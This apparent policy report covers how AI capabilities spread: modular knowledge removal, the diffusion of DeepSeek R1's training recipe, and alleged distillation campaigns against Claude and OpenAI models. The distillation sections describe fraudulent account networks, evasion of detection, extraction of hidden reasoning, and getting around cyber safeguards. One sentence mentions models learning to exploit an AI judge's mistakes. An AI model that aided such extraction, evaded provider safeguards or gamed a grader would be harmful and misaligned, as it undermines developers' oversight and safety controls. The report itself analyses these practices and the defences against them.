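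A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, GRAM keeps a large block of weights as a core and adds a small module for every sensitive subject. The output of the combined block is

core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + …

where x is the input and each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. During training, the label on a piece of text determines which weights change. When the text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the core learns from it only some of the time. When the text is ordinary, the core always learns, and the system occasionally switches on a random module so that the core gets used to working with or without it. The developer can later delete the virology module, and most of the specialised knowledge disappears with it.

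The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, about 16 billion tokens of general text, and 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the rare programming language Lisp. The researchers measured how well each model predicted text on a subject, then found the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict it equally well. They call this fraction the compute ratio. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as a fully trained ordinary model, and a lower ratio means it predicts less well. By this measure, one GRAM model came close to five separately filtered models while using a fifth of their total training compute.

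When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering, with a ratio for removed subjects of 0.60 compared with 0.85. The filter let unlabelled text on sensitive subjects through to the whole model, whereas the GRAM modules seem to have absorbed much of it. This would matter in practice because nobody can label every document in a web dataset. In a separate series of models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal became more effective as the models grew.

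The core keeps the ordinary English that a model needs to predict a virology paper, so a ratio of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the virology was left. The ratio also does not measure what the model could help a person do. Roland and colleagues simulated a mild attack, with about half a million tokens of fine-tuning text, some 600 times less than in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a better-supplied attacker to recover part of the knowledge, as would also happen with a filtered model. Their largest model was one seventy-fifth the size of the largest K2-Horizon model, and they did not test whether post-training would preserve the separation.

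For an open release, the developer would publish the model with the sensitive modules deleted. Anthropic mentioned this research in a July 2026 statement as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. A developer that needs only a public version could filter its training data instead, so GRAM mainly suits companies that also want to sell the full model to approved customers. Those companies would have to guard the modules closely, because a single leaked module could restore the missing knowledge in every public copy of the model it came from. In the main experiment, each module had 49 million parameters, about 6% of the size of the model, and switching it on restored the ability.

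### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Filtering training data works best when a model learns a dangerous subject from a small, recognisable set of documents that few users need. Much of the biology that worries researchers fits this description because it consists of precise facts from specialised papers. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish such knowledge from tendencies like rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. In other studies, filtering harmful or toxic text did not reliably make models safer.

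Hacking depends much less on rare facts. To find a vulnerability, a model has to read code, work out how it behaves in unusual conditions and test its guesses, much as a programmer does when fixing a bug. A filter that removed all the text that teaches these skills would also prevent the model from learning to program, and programming is one of the most valuable uses of open models. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an unsolved problem, and Roland and colleagues concede that abilities that overlap so heavily may be impossible to separate. Roland and colleagues trained their own cybersecurity module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted such papers, so they did not test whether deleting the module would make the model worse at breaking into a computer.

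Evidence also suggests that cyber skills grow after pre-training. GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training an existing base model, when it was too late to filter the pre-training data. Wallace and colleagues traced most of gpt-oss's failures on cyber tests to general problems such as poor time management and clumsy tool use. Developers want to fix those problems for all their customers, and each improvement is likely to make the model better at cyberattacks too.

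A developer can still leave security exercises out of post-training, and some Chinese developers have reportedly cut their models' cyber skills before release. But an attacker with a strong programming model and practice tasks could probably rebuild some of the missing skills. Leaving them out would also make the model less useful to defenders who rely on it to find flaws in their own software.

### Knowledge supplied at run time

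A model whose training data excluded a subject can still use information about it supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues produced 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested their models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, and an AI agent with a search tool can find such passages by itself. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use hazardous passages, even when the text contained the answer. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the passages, none of the defences held, alone or in combination.

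It is unclear how much this weakens the case for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person could have found it directly, so the model adds little. That argument is less convincing if the person would not understand the search results, since language models are good at explaining difficult texts. Casper and colleagues suggest, in favour of filtering, that a model that knows nothing about a field may also be poor at researching it, since human experts find better answers online than laypeople do. They knew of no test of this in large models.

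In cybersecurity, the information that filtering removes from training data is often public for good reasons. Filtering would not have prevented GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, for example, because the testers gave the model Mozilla's published security fixes at run time.

### Releasing only part of a model

A developer could instead share a model while keeping some control over it. In a split deployment, some layers run on the user's computer and the others on the developer's server. This slows the model down, because the two sides must exchange data for every token, and if the hidden part is small, attackers can easily reconstruct it. Hardware locking would tie a model to certified processors, which many users do not have. With homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data, users could hold an encrypted model but would need the developer to encrypt each request. Current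 systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest open ones. Casper and colleagues regard all three methods as possible steps before a full release. While these controls work, nobody outside the company can run the whole model independently, so it is not yet open-weight in the usual sense.

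## Why is a training recipe harder to contain than a file of weights?

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers, but rivals may still work out how it made the model. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a closed model trained to reason at length before it answers, and kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, compared with 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek published R1's weights with an account of the training, and a longer account followed in *Nature* in September 2025. Other teams began to reproduce the method within days of R1's release, so R1 is good evidence of how fast a recipe spreads and how much a reader can do with it.

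### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, to solve hard problems by working through them in writing. Developers usually begin by training a model on worked solutions, but the team suspected that this would limit the model to human ways of reasoning, so they gave it problems instead and rewarded it for correct answers.

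A program could check the answers to the problems. In mathematics, it compared the model's final answer with a reference and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In programming, it ran the model's code against test cases. The model earned a separate reward for writing its reasoning between two markers. The team did not use another AI model to judge the reasoning, because a model in training learns to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

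For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary, and Aᵢ is the attempt's advantage. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and that a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of the correct attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable. If 12 attempts had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a rare success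 changes the model more than a common one. GRPO also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The recipe therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds by itself. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that if the correct answer is already among a model's 15 most probable guesses, this kind of training can make it the most probable one. V3-Base was good enough for this on many problems.

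DeepSeek repeated the cycle for 10,400 steps, using 32 problems in each step. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer solutions and check its own work, although this stage of training included no examples of either. The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

To make R1, the team first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions and ran reinforcement learning again. They used the improved model to write about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on all of these. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Guo and colleagues put the cost of R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, excluding the base model and assuming two dollars per processor-hour.

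### What other teams reproduced

DeepSeek did not release the training code or data for R1. A week after the model appeared, Hugging Face launched *Open-R1* to rebuild them in public. The launch post listed what was still unknown: how DeepSeek had chosen its reasoning problems, which settings worked best for models of different sizes, and how much data and compute the method needed.

The algorithm itself was easy to copy. After another week, Hugging Face's *Open-R1* team reported in its first update that GRPO was now part of TRL, the company's free library for training language models. The update's example program has fewer than 20 lines. The team also listed several small reproductions that others had done with models of one to seven billion parameters.

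The best known was TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, which cost less than $30. The team trained a model with three billion parameters on a single type of number puzzle, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to check and revise its attempts, as R1-Zero had, but only for that puzzle. TinyZero showed that the learning mechanism works on a small scale. The Independent overstated this result in its headline, *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, which made it sound as if the team had rebuilt R1.

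Larger reproductions followed within months. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) lists 15 projects that applied reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The largest models had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size. Oat-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 43.3% on the AIME. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes this as the best result among open reproductions of R1-Zero at that point.

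| Model | Parameters | Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (DeepSeek) | 671 billion | Reinforcement learning | 77.9% |
| Oat-Zero | 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 43.3% |
| OpenR1-Distill (Hugging Face) | 7 billion | Fine-tuning on R1's solutions | 52.7% |
| TinyZero | 3 billion | Reinforcement learning on one puzzle | Not applicable |

Hugging Face planned three steps: train small models on R1's solutions to copy its abilities, reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and repeat the full process from a base model. On the page for its *Open R1* code, Hugging Face says it completed the first step in May 2025, four months after R1's release, but does not say it completed the other two. Only the first step relied on R1's outputs in place of DeepSeek's missing data.

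None of these projects rebuilt R1 at full size, but this does not prove that the recipe was inadequate. Most lacked the hardware, and a company that had it could download R1 instead. A fairer test would be a model that nobody can download, because a rival would then have a strong reason to pay to rebuild it.

By late 2026 the technique had become routine. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a complete experiment of this kind that cost $5.44 on one rented processor. At this scale, guarding the weights is pointless once the complete recipe is public, because anyone can use the published code and settings to recreate the models in about five and a half hours. The researchers deliberately kept none of their trained models for this reason.

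### Why recipes spread

The argument that nobody can contain a recipe for long has five premises, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

A training recipe is harder to contain than a weight file because it is short and even a fragment of it has some value. The central method of R1 fits in a formula and a few paragraphs. A rival who learned only that DeepSeek rewarded final answers and did not use an AI judge could skip a series of failed experiments. A weight file like Kimi K3's is enormous, and half of it would be useless by itself. Guards can watch for a terabyte leaving a data centre, but they can't detect someone describing part of a recipe in conversation.

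People can also restate a recipe in their own words, so a host trying to remove it has no fixed text or file to search for. GRPO now exists as equations, prose and code by many authors, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an introduction to the field, restates the idea behind R1 in a few sentences. A host can recognise a copied weight file more easily because the copies are identical, at least until someone modifies them.

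Staff know the recipe and can change employers. OpenAI names 21 people as foundational contributors to the reasoning research behind o1, along with seven leaders and a longer list of core contributors. One of the 21, Ilya Sutskever, left in 2024 and founded a competing company, and another, Shengjia Zhao, became chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab in 2025. Five of the people credited in the R1 paper had left DeepSeek's team by the time the list was published, though none of the 18 core contributors had. These moves created opportunities to pass on secrets, but they don't show that anyone did. Evidence of that is hard to find because former employees can use what they remember without copying anything.

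The knowledge can also be concentrated in very few people. Guo and colleagues credit one researcher, Junxiao Song, with proposing GRPO and introducing the rule-based rewards for mathematics. Even if a company secures its weights file, a researcher who resigns can take an idea like this with them.

Other teams may discover the same recipe independently. After R1's release, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had found ideas similar to those behind o1, as Hugging Face recorded at the time. Much of what DeepSeek used was already public. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, and Ai2 had described reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in its November 2024 report on the Tülu 3 models.

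However, DeepSeek, like every other competitor, knew from the release of o1 that long written reasoning was worth pursuing. DeepSeek was also alleged to have trained on OpenAI's outputs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used for V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but deny adding such material on purpose. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that he could not rule out the use of OpenAI's outputs, but that other laboratories' reproductions suggest the recipe works without them. The evidence that DeepSeek discovered the method independently is therefore stronger than the evidence that it developed the whole model independently.

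Finally, published weights reveal the architecture. To run a model, a user's software must do every calculation in the right order, so the developer has to disclose how many layers there are, what each one does and how they connect. Anyone who downloads R1 can see that it activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The weights do not reveal which documents the model learned from, in what order or with what rewards. But they give an imitator a trained model to start from, which is more useful than the architecture alone. Nearly all the projects that Zhang and colleagues list started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models or versions of them. Without an open-weight model, they would have had to pre-train a base model first.

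For these reasons, recipes leak more easily than weights. But a leaked recipe does less damage, because whoever gets it still has to build the model, and published recipes are seldom complete.

### What technical reports leave out

The first R1 report omitted many details, including, according to Zhang and colleagues, the data and settings for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The longer version gives the learning rates, the number of attempts per problem, and the size of each problem collection, such as 26,000 problems in mathematics and 17,000 in competitive programming. It also describes how the team built test cases for programming problems. An older model wrote programs to generate candidate test cases, and the team kept those that distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. But DeepSeek still did not publish the problems, the 800,000 fine-tuning examples or the training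 code.

Later Chinese reports have similar gaps, as a comparison with Ai2's full release makes clear.

| Component | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Final models | Final model | Final models and checkpoints from every stage |
| Method | Algorithm, main settings, order of stages | Technical report | Technical report and full code |
| Pre-training data | Total size and general sources | Method of collection | Published |
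| Post-training data | Counts by subject, a few examples | Not released | Published |
| Training software | Described, not released | Parts of the infrastructure code | Published |

Olmo 3's checkpoints let a researcher measure how much a particular set of documents contributed to the model. With R1 or Kimi K3, the researcher has to collect different data. If the new model then does worse, the researcher cannot tell whether the data, the settings or a programming error is the cause.

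The choice of data can matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues report that Hugging Face collected solutions to 220,000 mathematics problems and got better results from a selection of 94,000 than from the full set, possibly because the rest were too easy. Readers of a report that gave only the total would have been more likely to use the full set, which was the worse choice.

For mathematics and programming, other teams soon found substitutes for DeepSeek's problems. About 100 days after R1's release, Zhang and colleagues listed 16 public datasets for this kind of training, each with between 1,000 and 773,000 problems. All but two dealt mainly with mathematics or code. The teams that built the datasets had also worked out how to make problems suitable for automatic checking. ByteDance rewrote its questions so that every answer was a whole number, which made checking errors less likely. Another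 team discarded problems that a strong model failed eight times in a row, since many of them were probably faulty.

Training environments for agents are much harder to replace. A mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer, but an environment for long office tasks or network attacks needs working software, realistic files and a scoring program that the model cannot trick. R1 hardly improved on V3 at software engineering because, Guo and colleagues explain, each test took too long for them to apply reinforcement learning on a large scale. They also had no reliable automatic check for tasks such as writing. Developers have since made progress on agents, but they publish less about it. For example, the report that Z.ai provides in GLM-5.3's model card predates the post-training that produced the model's gains. Someone with that report and the weights of GLM-5.2 would have most of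 what went into GLM-5.3, but not that post-training.

A single full release can end some secrecy by revealing what others withheld. The K2-Horizon release, for instance, gives imitators a working example of how to train agents, even if the best models were trained with a different recipe.

### The skill that reports do not teach

Even complete data and code do not include everything the original team learned. A team has to recognise when a training run is going wrong, guess the cause and decide whether to continue, often while thousands of processors sit idle. People acquire this tacit knowledge mostly by doing the work or working alongside someone who does.

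In the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues compared GRPO with an older algorithm, PPO, which uses a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going. Most public versions of PPO fix one setting, λ, at 0.95. At that value, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO in mathematics, but at 1.0 it did almost as well. An outside team that tried only the usual value could have abandoned a method that works.

Running the models takes skill too. Hugging Face needed a week to find an efficient way to generate solutions with R1. Two servers with eight processors each could hold the model, but they could handle only eight requests at a time before running short of memory. Four servers could handle 32. The engineers then noticed that processors stood idle while the slowest answers in each batch finished, so they began sending new requests continuously. Any team without this experience would have lost time on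 these problems, although solving them required no new scientific idea.

Hugging Face then published the solution and the code, so the next team could skip that week. Training settings became public in the same way. DeepSeek's first report omitted the learning rates for the small models trained on R1's solutions, but by May 2025 Zhang and colleagues had collected typical values from the reproductions. Tacit knowledge is therefore a poor long-term barrier when many people repeat the same experiment and write about it. It lasts longer when an experiment costs millions of dollars, because few teams can repeat it and those that can are often competitors with reasons not to publish.

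Lack of skill as a barrier to using a recipe is most effective against people who were unlikely to build a frontier model anyway. ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi are among the organisations that reproduced parts of R1's training or published data for it, and Xiaomi applied the method to its own base model. Such companies already employ people with the necessary experience. An individual or a small criminal group does not, but would also have little reason to train a large model when comparable weights are available for download.

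### How long secrecy lasts

A general method seems to stay exclusive for only a few months once its results are public. OpenAI never published the recipe for o1, yet DeepSeek matched the model's mathematical performance four months after the preview. OpenAI had the method to itself for longer than that, because it had the method before it announced o1, and the announcement prompted others to look for it. A developer could therefore gain more time by concealing the breakthrough itself, but it would have to either forgo selling the product or accept that customers and rivals would notice the advance.

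Withholding settings and ordinary training data offers little further protection. DeepSeek waited about eight months to publish most of R1's settings, but by then other teams had found workable ones. Public collections of mathematics and programming problems appeared in less than half that time. Withholding the settings and data now would mainly inconvenience researchers who want to check DeepSeek's claims.

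Secrecy is most likely to protect recent post-training work: environments for long tasks, their scoring programs, and the record of what failed. These are expensive to build, cannot be seen in the weights, and have few public substitutes. How long they stay exclusive is uncertain, because no one has tracked the reproduction of such a recipe as closely as R1's. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough upper limit on that time, since it reflects limited hardware and every other obstacle as well as secrecy. In cybersecurity, AISI's tests and GLM-5.3's success with browser exploits suggest a limit of about four to seven months.

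A government or developer that wanted to use this delay would need to act before publication, and everyone else with the same knowledge would have to do the same. For a dangerous skill such as exploit development, it would be most useful to withhold the specialised environments and training examples, which a report can omit while still explaining the general method. Withholding them would probably slow a capable competitor by months, but it wouldn't affect a model that already has the skill.

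## How does distillation move capability from closed models to open ones?

A closed developer can keep its task environments and scoring programs secret, but it sells access to the model trained with them. Each answer reveals a little of what the model learned in post-training, and a rival that collects enough answers can train its own model on them. This process, called distillation, gives the rival some of the original model's capability without the training recipe. Closed developers and US officials say Chinese companies have done this on a very large scale.

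### How a student model learns from a teacher

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. In the standard form of distillation, the student learns from the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next word. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that assigns one word 90% and another 8%. The student learns more from those probabilities than it would from the chosen word alone. Customers of a closed model usually receive only the text, so an imitator has to learn from that.

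The imitator first writes prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as fixing a bug with software tools, and sends them to the teacher. It tries to record the teacher's reasoning as well as the answer, because the intermediate steps show how to solve similar problems. It then selects the good answers, for example by running the teacher's code or having another model grade the work, and fine-tunes the student on them. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the training reduces

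loss = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token that the student already expected with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that it expected with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. The training therefore changes the student most where it would have written something different.

Distillation takes much less computation than discovering the same behaviour by trial and error. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million scored attempts while it learned to reason that way. A teacher's solution gives the student a target for every token, even on problems the student could not have solved alone. Hugging Face's small model trained on R1's solutions also did better on the AIME than Oat-Zero, which used reinforcement learning alone, although the two projects also differed in other ways.

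A teacher model can also supply material for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some imitators used Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A rival that lacks a closed developer's tasks and scoring programs can thus use the developer's model to write tasks and grade answers instead.

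### What the samples leave out

The student learns only from the teacher's responses to the prompts it is sent, so it usually stays behind on skills that those prompts do not cover. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Z.ai's researchers prepared for GLM-5.3 by turning public collections of software vulnerabilities into hacking puzzles and trying to get Claude Fable to solve them. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai then collected solutions from another US company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. This effort suggests that ordinary programming answers were not enough to teach exploitation.

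Anthropic's own experiments partly suggest the opposite. The company says that a student's gains can spread to dangerous biology and cyber tasks even when the samples contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect is. The two findings are compatible if distillation improves a student's general reasoning but specialised skills still require their own examples. Anthropic adds that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the student.

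Imitators also start late, because they can't sample a teacher model until its developer sells access to it. By the time the student model is ready, that developer may have a better model.

### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with those of unrelated customers. In September Anthropic accused more developers and reported much higher numbers.

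| Company | February account | September account | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July | Software engineering, long tasks |
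| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | Reasoning, cyber skills |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Coding sessions, grading of answers |

These are counts of requests and replies, not of training examples. In one ten-day period, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

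The February post says Anthropic identified the companies by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests, and by matching details of some accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Industry partners also provided supporting reports. Anthropic caught MiniMax before the resulting model came out, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The post does not include the logs, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic on the attribution and the numbers. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and uses the same post to argue for export controls on chips.

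Microsoft and three US agencies have made similar accusations. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies. It called distillation the "critical core" of their development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The advisory is independent confirmation only to the extent that the agencies had evidence beyond what the developers gave them.

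### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a service on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop it. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing US models to avoid detection. He referred to information the government had but, as far as SiliconANGLE reports, did not publish any of it.

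Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, not from distillation. This leaves open whether the company trained on Claude's answers, since a developer can do so and still make most of its progress by other means. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded". A few days later, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the accusations lacked evidence and that many US companies distil Chinese models. The ministry also pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases.

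Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, also thought the interval was too short. Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, and he doubted that anyone could collect enough data, train a model and release it in two weeks. His argument makes it unlikely that most of K3's ability came from Fable. K3 could still have had a last round of fine-tuning on Fable's outputs, since all of Olmo 3's post-training took nine days, though on a far smaller model. Some people may also have had access to Fable before July, because eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* mentions a restriction on the model that began on 12 June.

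Later disclosures support a broader accusation than the one Kratsios made. Anthropic says that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's models in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, but that the great majority went to Opus, not Fable. OpenAI reported a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and said that people associated with Moonshot were at its core. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July, after K3's launch, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI was not sure that all the users were working together and did not say how often the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's evidence, if accurate, shows that Moonshot collected Claude's answers for training, but nobody has published evidence that K3's capabilities came from Fable's answers.

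### Technical countermeasures and their cost to users

Closed developers start by checking who holds an account. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it has tightened its checks on education, startup and security-research accounts, which fraudsters often exploit. These checks make extraction harder but don't stop it. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool of accounts. Some resellers use login details stolen from legitimate customers, whose accounts would pass an identity check. The checks also delay ordinary users and take away their anonymity, which probably affects students and small companies most. Anthropic doesn't publish how many legitimate users it wrongly blocks.

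Developers also search for suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on a request for careful data analysis that would look harmless on its own. OpenAI looks for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of artificial data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. Researchers who compare models do some of the same things, so they are more likely to be banned by mistake. This kind of detection also requires the developer to analyse everyone's traffic. Imitators can hide by forwarding real customers' questions, which look like normal use. The three US agencies found that some imitators automatically change routes after a block and test whether a provider has altered its answers to frustrate them, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn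 of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports.

Hiding the reasoning makes each answer less useful to a student model. Claude now provides a summary of its reasoning, and OpenAI sends customers an encrypted record that their software returns with the next request. In early July, independent researchers showed that they could still get models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reproduce hidden reasoning as plain text. Tom's Hardware says the attack no longer worked after the companies had acknowledged the researchers' report. Their work is the best public evidence that such extraction was possible, whoever was doing it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new accounts on its developer service from changing the earlier messages, tools or instructions on which the model's reasoning depends. These measures also affect honest developers, who can no longer read the full reasoning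 to find out why a model made a mistake and may have to redesign applications that edit old messages, perhaps to save money.

The most effective measure in these accounts was restricting access to the capability. Z.ai gave up on Fable because of its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic observed no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the public cannot use. But Fable's safeguards also block some requests from defenders, and they did not stop Z.ai from finding another company's model with weaker safeguards. A developer acting alone may therefore only divert imitators to a competitor's model.

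### Contracts, sanctions and new laws

Distillation is an ordinary technique that Anthropic uses to make smaller versions of its own models. Kratsios and the three agencies also call distillation itself legitimate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reserves the word "adversarial" for systematic and unauthorised use of another model's outputs, so the dispute is largely about permission. The July 2026 industry letter defending open weights takes a similar position, asking governments to deal with distillation through targeted legal and commercial frameworks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed that request in Anthropic's statement that month.

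Contracts are the simplest such framework, but they bind only those who accept them. The campaigns broke Anthropic's terms of service. SenseTime, another Chinese company that Anthropic accuses, allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors and so needed no account for that part of its training data. Strict terms also affect lawful customers. A startup that wants to fine-tune a small model on answers it has paid for must first check whether its contract allows this.

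Sanctions would affect companies that ignore contracts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility in July, and according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration's position offers a basis for acting against Chinese developers without restricting open-weight models in general. The Commerce Department could add developers to its Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before supplying a listed company with US technology. Financial sanctions could go further and deter US businesses from paying for Kimi's service or signing the agreement that Moonshot's licence requires of large hosts. China's Ministry of Commerce says that nearly 200 US startups asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

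The US government had apparently not imposed sanctions over distillation by late November. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for Entity List measures and for Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act of 22 October, would have the standards agency NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. It went to a House committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Both bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what their AI policy will look like.

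### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

Amodei believes distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the best American models, but cannot help them match or surpass those models. He also believes it lets them build better models than their chip supply would normally allow. If he is right, the short lag of Chinese open-weight models depends partly on continued access to closed ones.

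Nathan Lambert of Ai2 thinks distillation matters less and less as Chinese models approach the frontier and training shifts to reinforcement learning. He argues that if copying answers were enough, everyone could easily catch up with GLM or Kimi K3 by training on their outputs, and that has not happened. This is a good argument that distillation does not fully explain Chinese models' progress. Imitation alone also cannot easily explain how GLM-5.3 beat its teachers at finding software vulnerabilities in Z.ai's own tests. Lambert's argument is weaker against Amodei, who does not claim that distillation works without a strong base model, skilled staff and a lot of computation.

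The closed developers' countermeasures provide a rough test. If distillation contributes a lot, making it harder should slow the Chinese companies down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report of 26 November, cites unnamed people who say this has happened at Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, and one source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The sources also say Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta because data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become hard to get. These accounts contradict the idea that distillation hardly matters, and they are stronger evidence than a rival's accusations if the sources do have inside knowledge of the companies.

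They do not show how much it matters, partly because new US limits on renting chips abroad also threatened the same projects. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that less distillation slows the post-training behind intermediate releases, while less computing power hinders the pre-training of new flagships. Yet intermediate releases continued. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November with a shorter lag than K3 had, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, crediting a new design for its performance. Both companies may have been using data collected earlier, in which case the safeguards' effect would show only in 2027 models.

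## How much compute does a published recipe still require?

A developer with a complete recipe still needs compute to train the model, so the reported shortage of rented chips at Z.ai and Moonshot matters however much their engineers know. Obtaining and using a capability can require compute to train a model from scratch, fine-tune an existing one, and run it. Training from scratch takes by far the most. Anyone who downloads published weights can skip that step, but a developer who has only the recipe still has to do it.

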